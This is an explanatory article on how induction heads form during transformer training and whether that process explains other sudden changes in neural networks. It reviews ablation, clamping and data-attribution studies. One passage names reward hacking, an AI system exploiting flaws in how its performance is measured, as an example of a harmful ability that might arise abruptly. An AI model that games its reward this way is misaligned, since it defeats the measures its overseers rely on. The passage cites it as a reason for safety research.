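# Induction heads as a model for other sudden changes in neural network training

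## What happened when induction heads formed, and what it is taken to explain

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Training uses large amounts of text and a procedure called gradient descent, which slightly adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have given the actual next token a higher probability. The loss measures how inaccurate the predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. During training, the average loss over many tokens usually follows a smooth curve, falling steeply at first and then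 more and more slowly.

A model can make almost no progress on an ability for a long time and then acquire it within a short stretch of training. Researchers call this a phase change, a term borrowed from physics that doesn't imply a physical law here. The best-known example in language models happens early in training. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, abruptly get better at using the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. In the same period, a small mechanism called the induction head forms inside them. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic documented this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

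Researchers know what induction heads are and how they work, so the formation of these heads has become a candidate explanation for other abrupt changes. One is grokking, a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after a network has fitted its training examples. Another is the emergent ability, which is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. How widely the explanation applies depends first on what happened in the original case and how good the evidence for it is.

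### How an induction head works

A transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the text. The vector begins as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer adds to it in turn. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. Most transformers also have multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the vector at each position separately. A circuit is a small set of these components that together perform an identifiable computation.

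An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position. It compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and gives more attention to positions whose keys match better. It then adds the values, weighted by attention, to the current position, so attending to a position roughly means copying from it.

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. In the usual notation, it predicts [B] after [A][B] … [A]. Neel Nanda, one of the paper's co-authors, gave an example in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. If a text mentions "James Bond" and "James" comes up again later, it could be a different James, but the induction head raises the probability of "Bond" because that came next last time.

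It cannot do this alone. At the second "James" its query amounts to "James", while the position it has to attend to holds "Bond". What makes "Bond" the right place is the token in front of it, and a first-layer key at "Bond" contains nothing about that token. The circuit therefore needs two heads in different layers, and it works in three steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies across what it finds there. The vector at "Bond" now also records that "James" came before.
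2. In a later layer, the keys of the induction head draw on these records. Its query at the second "James" matches the key at "Bond", and it attends there.
3. The value it copies from that position represents "Bond" itself, which raises the probability of "Bond" as the next token.

The later head computes with the earlier head's output, which researchers call composition. A one-layer transformer cannot form the circuit because it has no earlier layer to carry out the first step.

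The rule works for any A and B, unlike a memorised table of word pairs. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where the ordinary statistics of language don't help. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's probability (copying). Their test takes 25 random tokens, repeats them four times and averages the share of attention that the head places on the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one.

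This definition specifies only how a head behaves, so heads that work in different ways can meet it. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, the same researchers saw signs of a second design, in which an earlier head passes on the position of the previous "James" and the later head shifts that position one step forward. Because both designs pass the test, finding induction heads in a large model shows only that some heads behave this way. The two-step circuit above is the likely cause, but the test doesn't prove it.

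Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research checked the construction independently, in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. In two-layer models without MLPs, he replaced each head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the performance lost by removing the head this restored. For the previous-token head, attending only to the preceding token recovered 99 percent. For the induction head, a simple pattern based on strict [A][B] … [A] matching recovered about 65 percent, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens raised this to about 75 percent. Even in these small models, the strict matching rule accounts for most but not all of what the induction head does.

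### The change during training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, each trained once. The small models had one to six layers. Some had only attention heads, which makes them easier to analyse, and others also had MLPs. The six full-scale models had 13 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) and 4 to 40 layers. The researchers measured each model at checkpoints, which are copies of its weights saved during training. They had 200 evenly spaced checkpoints for each small model but only 14 or 15 for each full-scale one.

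Olsson and colleagues' main measure is the in-context learning score, which is how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, averaged over many texts and given here as a positive number. A model that does not use anything beyond the first 50 tokens would score about zero. They say the choice of 50 and 500 is somewhat arbitrary, but other choices gave the same overall pattern. "In-context learning" more commonly means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which the score does not measure directly.

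The in-context learning score stayed below 0.15 nats until a model had seen roughly 2.5 billion tokens. It reached roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion tokens and stayed there. A score of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the right token is about one and a half times as high at position 500 as at position 50. For the small models, the change is listed somewhat earlier in the technical details, at approximately 1 to 3 billion tokens. For the large models, the change took up perhaps 1 or 2 percent of training.

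Induction heads formed in that same window, as shown by a sharp rise in the prefix-matching scores of some heads. The loss curve also showed its only bump of the training run, a short stretch in which it fell more steeply again after it had begun to flatten. Even a small bump is significant, because the curve averages over so many tokens that learning an ability like arithmetic would leave no visible trace on it. Olsson and colleagues also tracked each model's losses on a fixed set of 10,000 tokens to see how its predictions were changing, and found that the direction of change turned sharply in the same window. One-layer models showed none of these changes. They formed no induction heads, their loss curves had no bump, and their in-context learning scores never rose much.

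The changes in individual predictions fit the mechanism too. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys". They became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would produce that mistake, which a general improvement in language skill would be unlikely to cause. The researchers grant that one paragraph is anecdotal, but they report the same tendency in systematic comparisons.

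Several things weaken the observation. The most obvious is that the full-scale models have few checkpoints. These are spaced at doubling intervals, so four of the six models have one checkpoint at about 2.1 billion tokens and the next at about 4.3 billion. For the full-scale models, "abrupt" can therefore mean little more than "between one checkpoint and the next few", and two changes that fall in the same gap may not have happened together. The small models avoid this problem, but their learning rate, the size of the steps that gradient descent takes, was still increasing over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps the start of their change. This is unlikely to be the explanation, because the one-layer models followed the same schedule and did not show the change. But all models trained on a given dataset also saw the same texts in the same order, and each was trained only once, so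 these data cannot show how much the timing varies by chance.

The objection that Olsson and colleagues take most seriously is that other mechanisms may have formed at the same time as induction heads. During this window, the models may be learning for the first time to make heads in different layers work together. Induction heads would then be one product of that ability, and in-context learning would depend on several others, so the two would rise together without induction heads causing in-context learning.

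After the change, the score is oddly similar across model sizes, at about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better throughout a text, but they gain most of their advantage in the first ten tokens, before the part of the text that the score measures. The change therefore benefits small and large models about equally, so the score is a poor guide to the abilities that set large models apart.

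### Interventions

To get beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. In a normal transformer the key at a position in the first layer depends on the token at that position. They let it depend on the preceding token as well. Where k(j) is the ordinary key at position j, each head in the modified models uses

k′(j) = σ(α) · k(j) + (1 − σ(α)) · k(j−1)

Here α is a number that the head learns in training, and the function σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. When σ(α) = 1, the head is an ordinary one, and when σ(α) = 0, its key at "Bond" is the key for "James", which the previous-token head would otherwise have had to supply. Olsson and colleagues call this a "smeared key". It provides the first half of the circuit, which should make induction possible in a single layer.

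If induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the change, and deeper ones might go through it sooner. If induction heads are one contributor among several, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the change, while an ordinary one-layer model trained the same way did not. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than its ordinary counterpart. This is good evidence against coincidence. It is also some evidence against the idea that a general capacity for joining heads across layers explains everything, since a one-layer model has no layers to join. However, the experiment covered only models with one and two layers. The researchers interpret induction heads as the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning,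 which leaves room for other mechanisms in bigger networks.

The second intervention was ablation, which means removing a component from a model to see what it contributed. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads across the checkpoints of the small models. They ran each model once and recorded where every head attended. Then they ran it again with one head's output set to zero, keeping all the attention patterns as recorded. This isolates what a head adds to the prediction through its output. However, a previous-token head contributes by directing the induction head's attention, and the recorded patterns preserve that contribution even when the head is removed. The ablations therefore test the induction head, the second half of the circuit, but provide little evidence about the previous-token head, the first half.

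In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads, from the start of the change to the end of training. Removing most other heads even increased measured in-context learning, probably because some tokens can be predicted either with or without the earlier context. When the model gets worse at predicting them without it, the context can improve its predictions more.

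The results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs because heads and MLPs interact. Removing a head can disrupt an MLP that merely relied on its usual output, and when two heads do the same job, removing only one can understate its importance. Olsson and colleagues also list two findings as unexplained. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the score from removing the others. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that is not an induction head developed late in training, and removing it resembled undoing the whole change.

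They ran no ablations on the full-scale models, where the cost would have been far higher. Their own grading of the evidence, which gives the strongest argument for each case, reflects this:

| Claim about in-context learning | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
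| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also offers examples and an extrapolation for the large models. Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model pass the random-token test and also do more abstract things. One attends from a word in an English sentence to the next word needed in its French or German version. Another works on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It places about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines with the same kind of pairing. A mechanism that matches similar meanings instead of identical tokens could support much in-context learning, but a few chosen heads cannot show how much it actually supports.

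Every curve looks alike in small and large models, so the mechanism is probably the same in both. Nanda told AXRP that this argument, the paper's sixth and last, is "kind of cheating", though he believes its conclusion. The argument relies on the measurements that are weakest in large models. Olsson and colleagues also acknowledge that larger models have more heads and could form other multi-head circuits during the same period of training. Later experiments on larger models examined this question.

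### From one case to a general explanation

Olsson and colleagues were the first to suggest that researchers might learn about other sudden changes from the formation of induction heads. They call it a possible "Rosetta stone" linking the largely separate studies of circuits, of how networks change during training, and of scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow. One-layer transformers were already known to follow different scaling laws from deeper ones, and Olsson and colleagues suggest that this is because they lack induction heads. As far as they knew, nobody had previously given a mechanistic account of a phase change in machine learning. The most similar phenomenon they could name was grokking, because it also happens during training.

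"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives safety as one reason to study the phase change closely. If an ability can appear abruptly, so can a harmful one, and developers would have little time to prepare. Its example is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting flaws in how its performance is measured. Earlier work had found that reward hacking can begin abruptly, and the paper suggests that a close study of one phase change could yield lessons for such cases. None of its experiments involves a dangerous behaviour.

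In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) tied grokking to phase changes and speculated that any circuit whose parts have to work together forms abruptly. A smooth loss curve would then be the sum of many small jumps, and induction heads would stand out only because they affect the loss enough to be visible. Nanda called this a "toy hypothesis" on the AXRP podcast and said that few people had checked how other circuits form. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) suggested that someone who understands a circuit may be able to find a progress measure for it, a quantity that changes smoothly before the sudden change in behaviour and is causally linked to it. The hope is that such a measure could give early warning of the change.

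An explanation that starts from a bump in the loss curve and extends to predicting dangerous abilities can be divided into five claims, some of which may hold where others fail. The division is this reference's own, not Olsson and colleagues' or Nanda's. The experiments of 2022 bear mainly on the first three claims. The smeared-key result has some bearing on the fourth, since supplying one half of the circuit made the change happen earlier. The fifth is so far only an expectation.

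1. Sharpness: the behaviour changes within a short stretch of training. It would count against this if the improvement spread out over most of training as soon as a finer measure replaced a coarse one.
2. Circuit: an identifiable circuit forms inside the network in that same stretch. A sudden change that researchers can trace to no particular set of components would tell against it, and so would a circuit that forms at some other time.
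3. Cause: the formation of the circuit produces the change in behaviour. This fails if the behaviour arrives just as usual in models that cannot form the circuit, or survives when someone removes it.
4. Composition: the change is abrupt because the circuit has parts that bring little or no benefit until they are joined. Equally abrupt changes in mechanisms with a single part would be evidence against it, as would a case in which supplying one finished part did nothing to hasten the rest.
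5. Precursor: at least one part of the circuit is measurable before the behaviour appears. The claim is wrong where the parts show up only together with the behaviour, and it is useless for warning where they show up just as often in training runs in which the behaviour never comes.

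## Why the change is abrupt: parts that are useless until they are joined

In an untrained transformer, the weights are small random numbers and neither half of the induction circuit works. If gradient descent strengthens the previous-token head a little, the vector at "Bond" holds a faint record of "James", but the predictions hardly change because no later head uses that record yet. Likewise, a later head that looks for such records hardly helps until an earlier head supplies them. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much the change would lower the loss, and strengthening one half of the circuit lowers the loss only to the extent that the other half works. While both halves are weak, both gradients are therefore tiny, and the loss stays on a plateau, where it barely falls. As each half grows stronger, it increases the other's gradient, so the circuit comes together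 quickly.

This is the composition claim. Its core is a fact about multiplication, and two numbers are enough to show it.

### What a product of weights does

Let a and b be the strengths of the two parts, and let their product ab be the strength of the circuit, which should reach 1. Take the loss to be (1 − ab)²/2. Under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

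da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab)

The b in front of the first bracket is the scaling just described: when b is close to zero, a hardly moves. If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and the circuit's strength s = ab follows

ds/dt = 2s(1 − s)

The solution is an S-shaped curve. If each weight starts at 0.01, s starts at 0.0001 and reaches one half at time 4.6 (the unit of time is arbitrary, so only comparisons matter). If s starts at 0.00000001, it reaches one half at time 9.2. In both cases, s takes 2.2 units of time to rise from 10 to 90 percent.

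A part that works alone can be modeled as a single weight u with loss (1 − u)²/2, so that du/dt = 1 − u. Starting from zero, u also takes 2.2 units of time to rise from 10 to 90 percent, but it passes 10 percent at time 0.1, so there is no plateau. The product therefore adds a long delay without changing the speed of the rise, and what looks like a burst of fast learning happens at an ordinary pace.

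By time 2.3, halfway through the shorter wait, s has grown a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, while the loss has fallen by only 2 percent. A progress measure is possible in a case like this because measuring s directly would show steady growth while the loss curve is still nearly flat.

Adding a third factor makes the wait much longer. If each weight starts at 0.01, the product of three weights reaches one half at about time 99, compared with 4.6 for two weights, though the rise itself still takes only about 2 units of time. The wait is longer because a weight grows at a rate proportional to its own size when there are two factors, but to the square of its size when there are three, and that square starts at 0.0001.

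Starting size matters too, because a product causes a long wait only if its factors start far below their final values. If a and b both start at 0.5, their product reaches one half at time 0.55, and hardly anyone would call that a plateau. Without this condition, we would expect most learning to look abrupt, which it doesn't, since almost every computation in a neural network multiplies weights together.

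### Supplying finished parts during training

If b is fixed at its final value of 1, the first rate becomes 1 − a and the plateau disappears. This suggests testing whether a network given one finished part from the first step of training learns the rest after a shorter wait. Olsson and colleagues ran a test of this kind in their smeared-key experiment, which made the previous token available to the first layer's keys. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit piece by piece in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*

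The researchers trained transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image from one of the same two classes. The model had to predict the third image's label. Because the labels were reassigned at random in every sequence, the model could not succeed by memorising them. It soon reached 50 percent accuracy by choosing between the two labels in the sequence, stayed there, and then rose abruptly to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed.

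Singh and colleagues supplied a part using a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they overwrote the model's internal activations with the values that a perfect version of the part would produce, so gradient descent had to learn only the rest.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
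| Attention pattern of a previous-token head | Everything else | Nearly the same |
| Complete previous-token head | Matching, and copying the label | Plateau, then a change lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying of the label | Previous-token head, and matching | Short plateau, then a change lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
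| Previous-token head and matching | Copying the label | Smooth decline, no plateau |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact: the previous-token head, the match between the induction head's query and the right key, and the copying of the label to the output. Most earlier explanations had treated the copying as easy.

Supplying the previous-token head's attention pattern hardly affected the timing, which is awkward for the composition claim. But attending to the right place is not enough, because the head must also copy useful information forward. When the researchers supplied the head's output as well, the change took less than half as long. Some of that gain may come from the method, because this clamp also kept apart two kinds of information that the model normally has to store in the same vector.

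Singh and colleagues also tested the scaling itself by clamping one second-layer head to attention patterns that ranged from full attention on the correct label to equal attention on the correct and wrong labels. As the pattern got worse, the loss curve gradually changed from a smooth decline to the usual plateau and drop. This follows from the factor b in the equation, which means that one part can learn faster when the other works better. When the head attended only to the wrong label, the loss again declined smoothly, because the model learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one. So even a part that is wrong can evidently help the others learn faster if it is informative.

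Whether a part counts as finished also depends on the rest of the network. When the researchers installed first-layer weights from a fully trained model, the second layer learned much faster if that model had started from the same seed rather than a different one. Two models can store the same record in different directions of their vectors, so a head that reads from one direction gets little from a record stored in another.

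The data determine which part delays the others. When each part was learned on its own, adding classes of characters slowed matching but not copying, and adding labels greatly slowed copying but not matching. Either change usually delayed the whole circuit, although with some seeds a model with 15 labels formed it as quickly as one with 10.

One result from Singh and colleagues is a problem for the precursor claim. They also followed the parts through an ordinary training run, measuring at each checkpoint how well the model would do if the other parts were perfect. By this measure, copying appeared earlier than the rest but still abruptly, although it develops smoothly when the other parts are in place throughout training. In an ordinary run, each part's development depends on the others, so a monitor may show them all jumping at nearly the same time. Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis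 of data dependence and abrupt learning in an in-context classification task*, had used similar progress measures to study the sudden formation of induction heads in a three-layer network. Singh and colleagues regard that evidence as correlational, and clamping led them to a different set of three parts.

The main results held for five seeds, but the models were small enough to train on a laptop in about seven minutes and learned only one task. Spare heads help a model learn the task sooner, even when the finished circuit doesn't need them. All eight second-layer heads showed some induction behaviour, and a model with only one of them active, whichever it was, still learned the task, but somewhat later.

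### Finding one position among many

In the product example, the weights start small because someone chose small numbers, but a transformer starts weak because an untrained head spreads its attention almost evenly. In a text of 512 tokens, each token gets about 0.2 percent of the attention. If the right prediction depends on a single token, almost none of the useful signal reaches the output.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, calculated how long the resulting plateau should last. Their model receives T random vectors of d numbers each, and the correct output is a fixed linear function of the last vector. It has to learn to attend to the last position and to apply the right function. Let w measure how well its weights match the function, and let Δa be the amount by which the attention score of the last position exceeds the others. Both begin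 at zero, and at first they follow

dw/dt = (1 + Δa)/(T√d) and dΔa/dt = w/(T√d)

Attention gets no gradient until w has grown, so the model starts learning the function first. After that, progress on each speeds up the other. The length of the plateau is roughly proportional to T√d, so doubling the text length T roughly doubles the plateau. Simulations matched this scaling almost exactly. If the relevant vector occurs B times in the text, an untrained model already gives it B times as much attention, and the plateau is shorter by a factor of about B.

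Showing one vector more often across the whole training set also shortened the plateau, even on test data without that repetition. But the advantage was temporary, and in more realistic models this kind of repetition can lead to overfitting.

Zucchet and colleagues then trained ordinary two-layer transformers on a harder version of the task, in which the positions of the relevant vectors varied. The drop was still abrupt, but the plateau now grew as T to the power 0.80 and d to the power 1.29, so doubling the length of the text made the plateau about 74 percent longer. In a recall task that an induction head can solve, the drop came later when the text had more pairs or the vocabulary was larger. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also finds that the heads emerge more slowly when the context is longer, and suggests that text in which items recur in clusters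 helps because it shortens the distance over which a head has to attend. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) treats the timing for natural text as a forecasting problem.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, examined the internals of a model while its loss was flat. Their main task gives the model 16 numbers and asks for the sum of each neighbouring pair, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The first output is a copy of the first number. The model, which has one layer and one attention head, learned the copy quickly and then stalled. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80 percent of its outputs were the same as the next one, and the vectors at different output positions had become almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. The share of attention on the positions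 needed for the sums rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved, and reached nearly 0.8 by the end.

Gopalani and Hu then changed the attention directly. Multiplying attention at the right positions by ten from the start of training shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened the plateau. The plateau disappeared when they installed the attention weights and embeddings of a fully trained model and trained only the later components. It remained when they installed the trained MLP, or the trained embeddings and output layer. The repetition and the near-parallel vectors also occur early in the training of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo, but Gopalani and Hu intervened on attention only in the small models.

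### Simpler solutions that come first

A model on a plateau has usually learned a partial solution. The model of Singh and colleagues chose between two labels, and the one trained by Gopalani and Hu copied the first number. These partial solutions may prolong the plateau, but finding one isn't evidence that it does, because a model stuck for any other reason would also learn the easy parts in the meantime. To test this, researchers would have to remove the partial solution and see whether the plateau gets shorter.

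In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences that each came from a different Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Most of the chains had two or three states. The best strategy is to look up what has followed the current state earlier in the sequence. The transformers learned to do this with a statistical induction head, which calculates probabilities from all earlier occurrences of the current state. They first gave every state the same probability, then predicted from how often each state had occurred in the sequence, and then switched rapidly to the full solution.

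When the researchers changed the training sequences so that these frequencies no longer helped, the models reached the full solution sooner, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. In a chain that visits all states equally often, for example, counting visits doesn't help predict the next state. Edelman and colleagues conclude only that the simpler solution may delay the better one. Their caution is sensible, because the changed sequences could also have made the full solution easier to learn directly.

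Their mathematical analysis of a simplified model also supports the composition explanation, because the first layer's learning signal depends on how close the second layer is to its final weights. The analysis implied that the first layer would temporarily attend more to tokens an odd number of positions back, although only the previous token is useful. The researchers found this pattern in real transformers.

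### Whether particular texts trigger the change

All these explanations rest on the assumption that the abruptness comes from the network's response to ordinary data. In principle, an unusual batch of texts could set off the change instead. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, provide evidence against this possibility from four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, which they retrained on the original text. They looked for the training samples that most strengthened a chosen induction head, using influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one sample counted slightly more.

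Removing the most influential samples, about a tenth of those examined, delayed or suppressed the head. Duplicating them brought it forward, while doing the same to random samples had almost no effect. Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, including XML files, LaTeX, database rows and strings of gibberish. This agrees with what Zucchet and colleagues predicted about repetition within a text. Repetition doesn't fully explain their influence, though, because samples with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens had a weaker effect. Synthetic samples modelled on the influential ones for the smallest model raised the heads' scores by about 10 to 16 percent in all four models.

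The influential samples arrived at an even rate, although the head formed abruptly. In the smallest model, Chen and colleagues replaced the ones in steps 1400 to 1500 with influential samples from earlier or later, and these worked about as well. In another run, they masked the gradients of 95 percent of the samples in the window, and the head still developed.

The researchers calculated influence only for the period in which the head forms, steps 1000 to 1999 in the smallest model, so the even spread doesn't describe the whole of training. Within that period, the top tenth of samples still accounts for up to half of the total influence. The masking may have covered only 100 of those steps, and it removed samples at random, influential and ordinary alike. About 51 of the 1,024 samples in each masked step remained, enough for a noisier estimate of the same average gradient. The heads evidently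 don't depend on particular texts, but the experiment can't show that they would form without repetitive texts.

Chen and colleagues describe a steady accumulation that leads to a sudden change once the model has seen a critical number of tokens. The product example needs no such threshold. Under constant pressure from the data, s grows exponentially, but this growth visibly changes the loss only near the end.

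In-context learning rose and fell with the heads under the same interventions. Chen and colleagues present this as direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, though they grant that hidden confounders remain possible. One possible confounder is the repetitive text, which might also teach a model to use its context in other ways.

### Which experiments separate the explanations

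Composition and sparse attention overlap as explanations. In the equations of Zucchet and colleagues, an attention pattern and the weights that use its output strengthen each other, which is composition within a single layer. The original claim about composition concerned heads in different layers, so it cannot explain the plateau that Gopalani and Hu found with one layer and one head. A broader version, in which a "part" can also be a factor within one head, does cover that case. But it applies to nearly everything in a network, and it explains abruptness only together with a reason why some factors start so small, such as attention being spread evenly over a long text.

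Changing the length of the text tests for this. The bare product makes no prediction about length, whereas the sparse-attention account predicts a longer wait for longer text, which researchers have observed. Supplying a part unrelated to attention tests whether attention is the only obstacle, and here the results conflict. The wait shrank when Singh and colleagues supplied the label copying, but not when Gopalani and Hu supplied a trained MLP. The difference in tasks may fully explain the conflict. The methods also differ, because Gopalani and Hu installed weights, and a trained MLP needs input in a form that freshly initialised embeddings and attention don't yet produce. Clamping the MLP's function in their task, instead of installing its weights, would help settle this.

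Competition from simpler solutions looks more like an aggravating factor than a cause. When Singh and colleagues supplied the previous-token head and the matching, the loss fell smoothly even though the model could still have learned only to choose between the two labels. Edelman and colleagues' result suggests that an easy shortcut can lengthen a delay that has other causes.

Nobody in these studies clamped parts of a language model trained on ordinary text. In such a model, a part may be useful before the circuit is complete. A previous-token head can lower the loss without any induction head, because two preceding tokens predict the next one better than a single token does. Consistent with this, the period that Chen and colleagues chose for the previous-token head ends before the one for the induction head in all four Pythia models, by 800 steps in the smallest and by 100 in the others.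 These cut-offs are the researchers' own and are only rough evidence of order. If the order is right, the previous-token head is already in place while the induction head is still forming, and the change is abrupt in language models mainly because of the joining of matching and copying.

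## Whether a circuit causes the change in language models

Singh and colleagues identified what delayed learning in a small network by giving it one finished part of the circuit at a time. A language model trained on ordinary text learns thousands of things at once, and many of them change during any stretch of training, so it is much easier to find a circuit that forms when an ability appears (the circuit claim) than to show that the circuit produces the ability (the cause claim).

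### What different experiments can show

Suppose an attention head and an ability both appear between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a training run. The head may produce the ability. But another change, such as better word representations, may have made both possible, or the head may be a by-product that contributes nothing. Repeating the run with other seeds helps a little. If the head contributes to the ability, the ability should appear late in runs where the head forms late, although a shared cause would produce the same pattern.

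Ablation goes further by testing whether a trained model still has the ability without the head. Instead of setting the head's output to zero, researchers often replace it with the head's average output over many texts, so that later layers receive something close to their usual input. Both versions can mislead because the parts of a trained network have adapted to each other. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) compare some structures to the human tailbone, because they may form early, lose their use and still be so entangled with the rest of the network that removing them does damage. Even when an ablation avoids this problem, it tests the model at only one checkpoint. It doesn't show that the formation of the circuit caused the ability to develop, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research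 on the internal mechanisms of neural networks.

In patching, researchers copy an internal quantity from a later checkpoint into an earlier one that lacks the ability. If the ability appears, the earlier model was missing only that quantity. But the later model computed the quantity using everything else it had learned, so the patch may supply more than the researchers intended.

The most direct test is to change training so that the circuit forms earlier, later or not at all, and see how the ability changes. The smeared keys did this through the architecture, but it can also be done through the loss. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes training a one-billion-parameter model while ignoring its loss on every token that an induction head could predict (13.2 billion of 41.7 billion tokens), to weaken the pressure to form induction heads. Interventions like this rarely affect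 only the circuit. In this case, the model also gets no feedback on almost a third of its text.

### Induction heads in large models

Olsson and colleagues ablated heads only in small models. Later researchers ablated heads in larger models and tested few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task and the model has to solve one more.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, with 8 and 20 billion parameters. They scored every head on repeated random tokens and replaced the outputs of the top 1 or 3 percent with averages. In Llama-3-8B, 1 percent is about 10 of 1,024 heads. For comparison, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers. In one task, the model had to label a sequence of four letters "Foo" if two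 letters alternated, as in X H X H, and "Bar" otherwise. With ten examples in the prompt, its accuracy in percent was as follows, where guessing would score 50:

| Model | Nothing removed | 1% induction heads | 1% random heads | 3% induction heads | 3% random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| InternLM2-20B | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |

Results on ordinary language tasks were similar but less uniform. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much accuracy improved with ten examples compared with none. In Llama-3-8B, removing induction heads amounting to 1 percent of all heads cut this improvement by 64 percent on a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, while removing random heads cut it by 12 percent. On a sentiment task, removing the induction heads eliminated the improvement. On hate-speech detection, removing induction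 heads wasn't clearly worse than removing random ones.

Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that induction requires, from each token to the tokens that followed similar ones earlier. On the abstract tasks, this usually hurt performance about as much as removing the heads did in Llama-3-8B, and more in InternLM2-20B. These heads therefore seem to matter because of where they attend, and not because of some unrelated function.

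In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) came close to the opposite conclusion. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function-vector heads use the examples in a prompt to compute a function vector, which is an internal summary of a task such as naming a country's capital. To find these heads, researchers average each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, insert the head's average output, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

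Few heads are both induction heads and function-vector heads. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2 percent of each type did not overlap at all, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. But function-vector heads typically have higher induction scores than 90 to 95 percent of all heads, so removing a model's best induction heads can also remove some of its function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell about as much as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference between the effects of the two removals grew with model size.

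Part of this contrast comes from how researchers select the heads. They identify function-vector heads by whether their output improves few-shot answers, and induction heads by their attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for selecting and testing heads, but heads that help with some few-shot tasks will probably help with others too. The selection method doesn't account for the finding that induction heads made little difference in the larger models once the overlap between the two groups was removed.

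The two sets of results may still be compatible. Crosbie and Shutova didn't separate the two groups of heads, so some of the heads they removed may have worked through function vectors. Their blocking experiment can't rule this out. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the heads with the strongest effect attend mainly to the answers in the examples, and the block covered those positions. The tasks also differ, and copying could be essential for choosing between "Foo" and "Bar" in a classification task, where the right label is normally in the prompt for an induction head to copy, but nearly useless for naming the capital of a country that hasn't come up yet.

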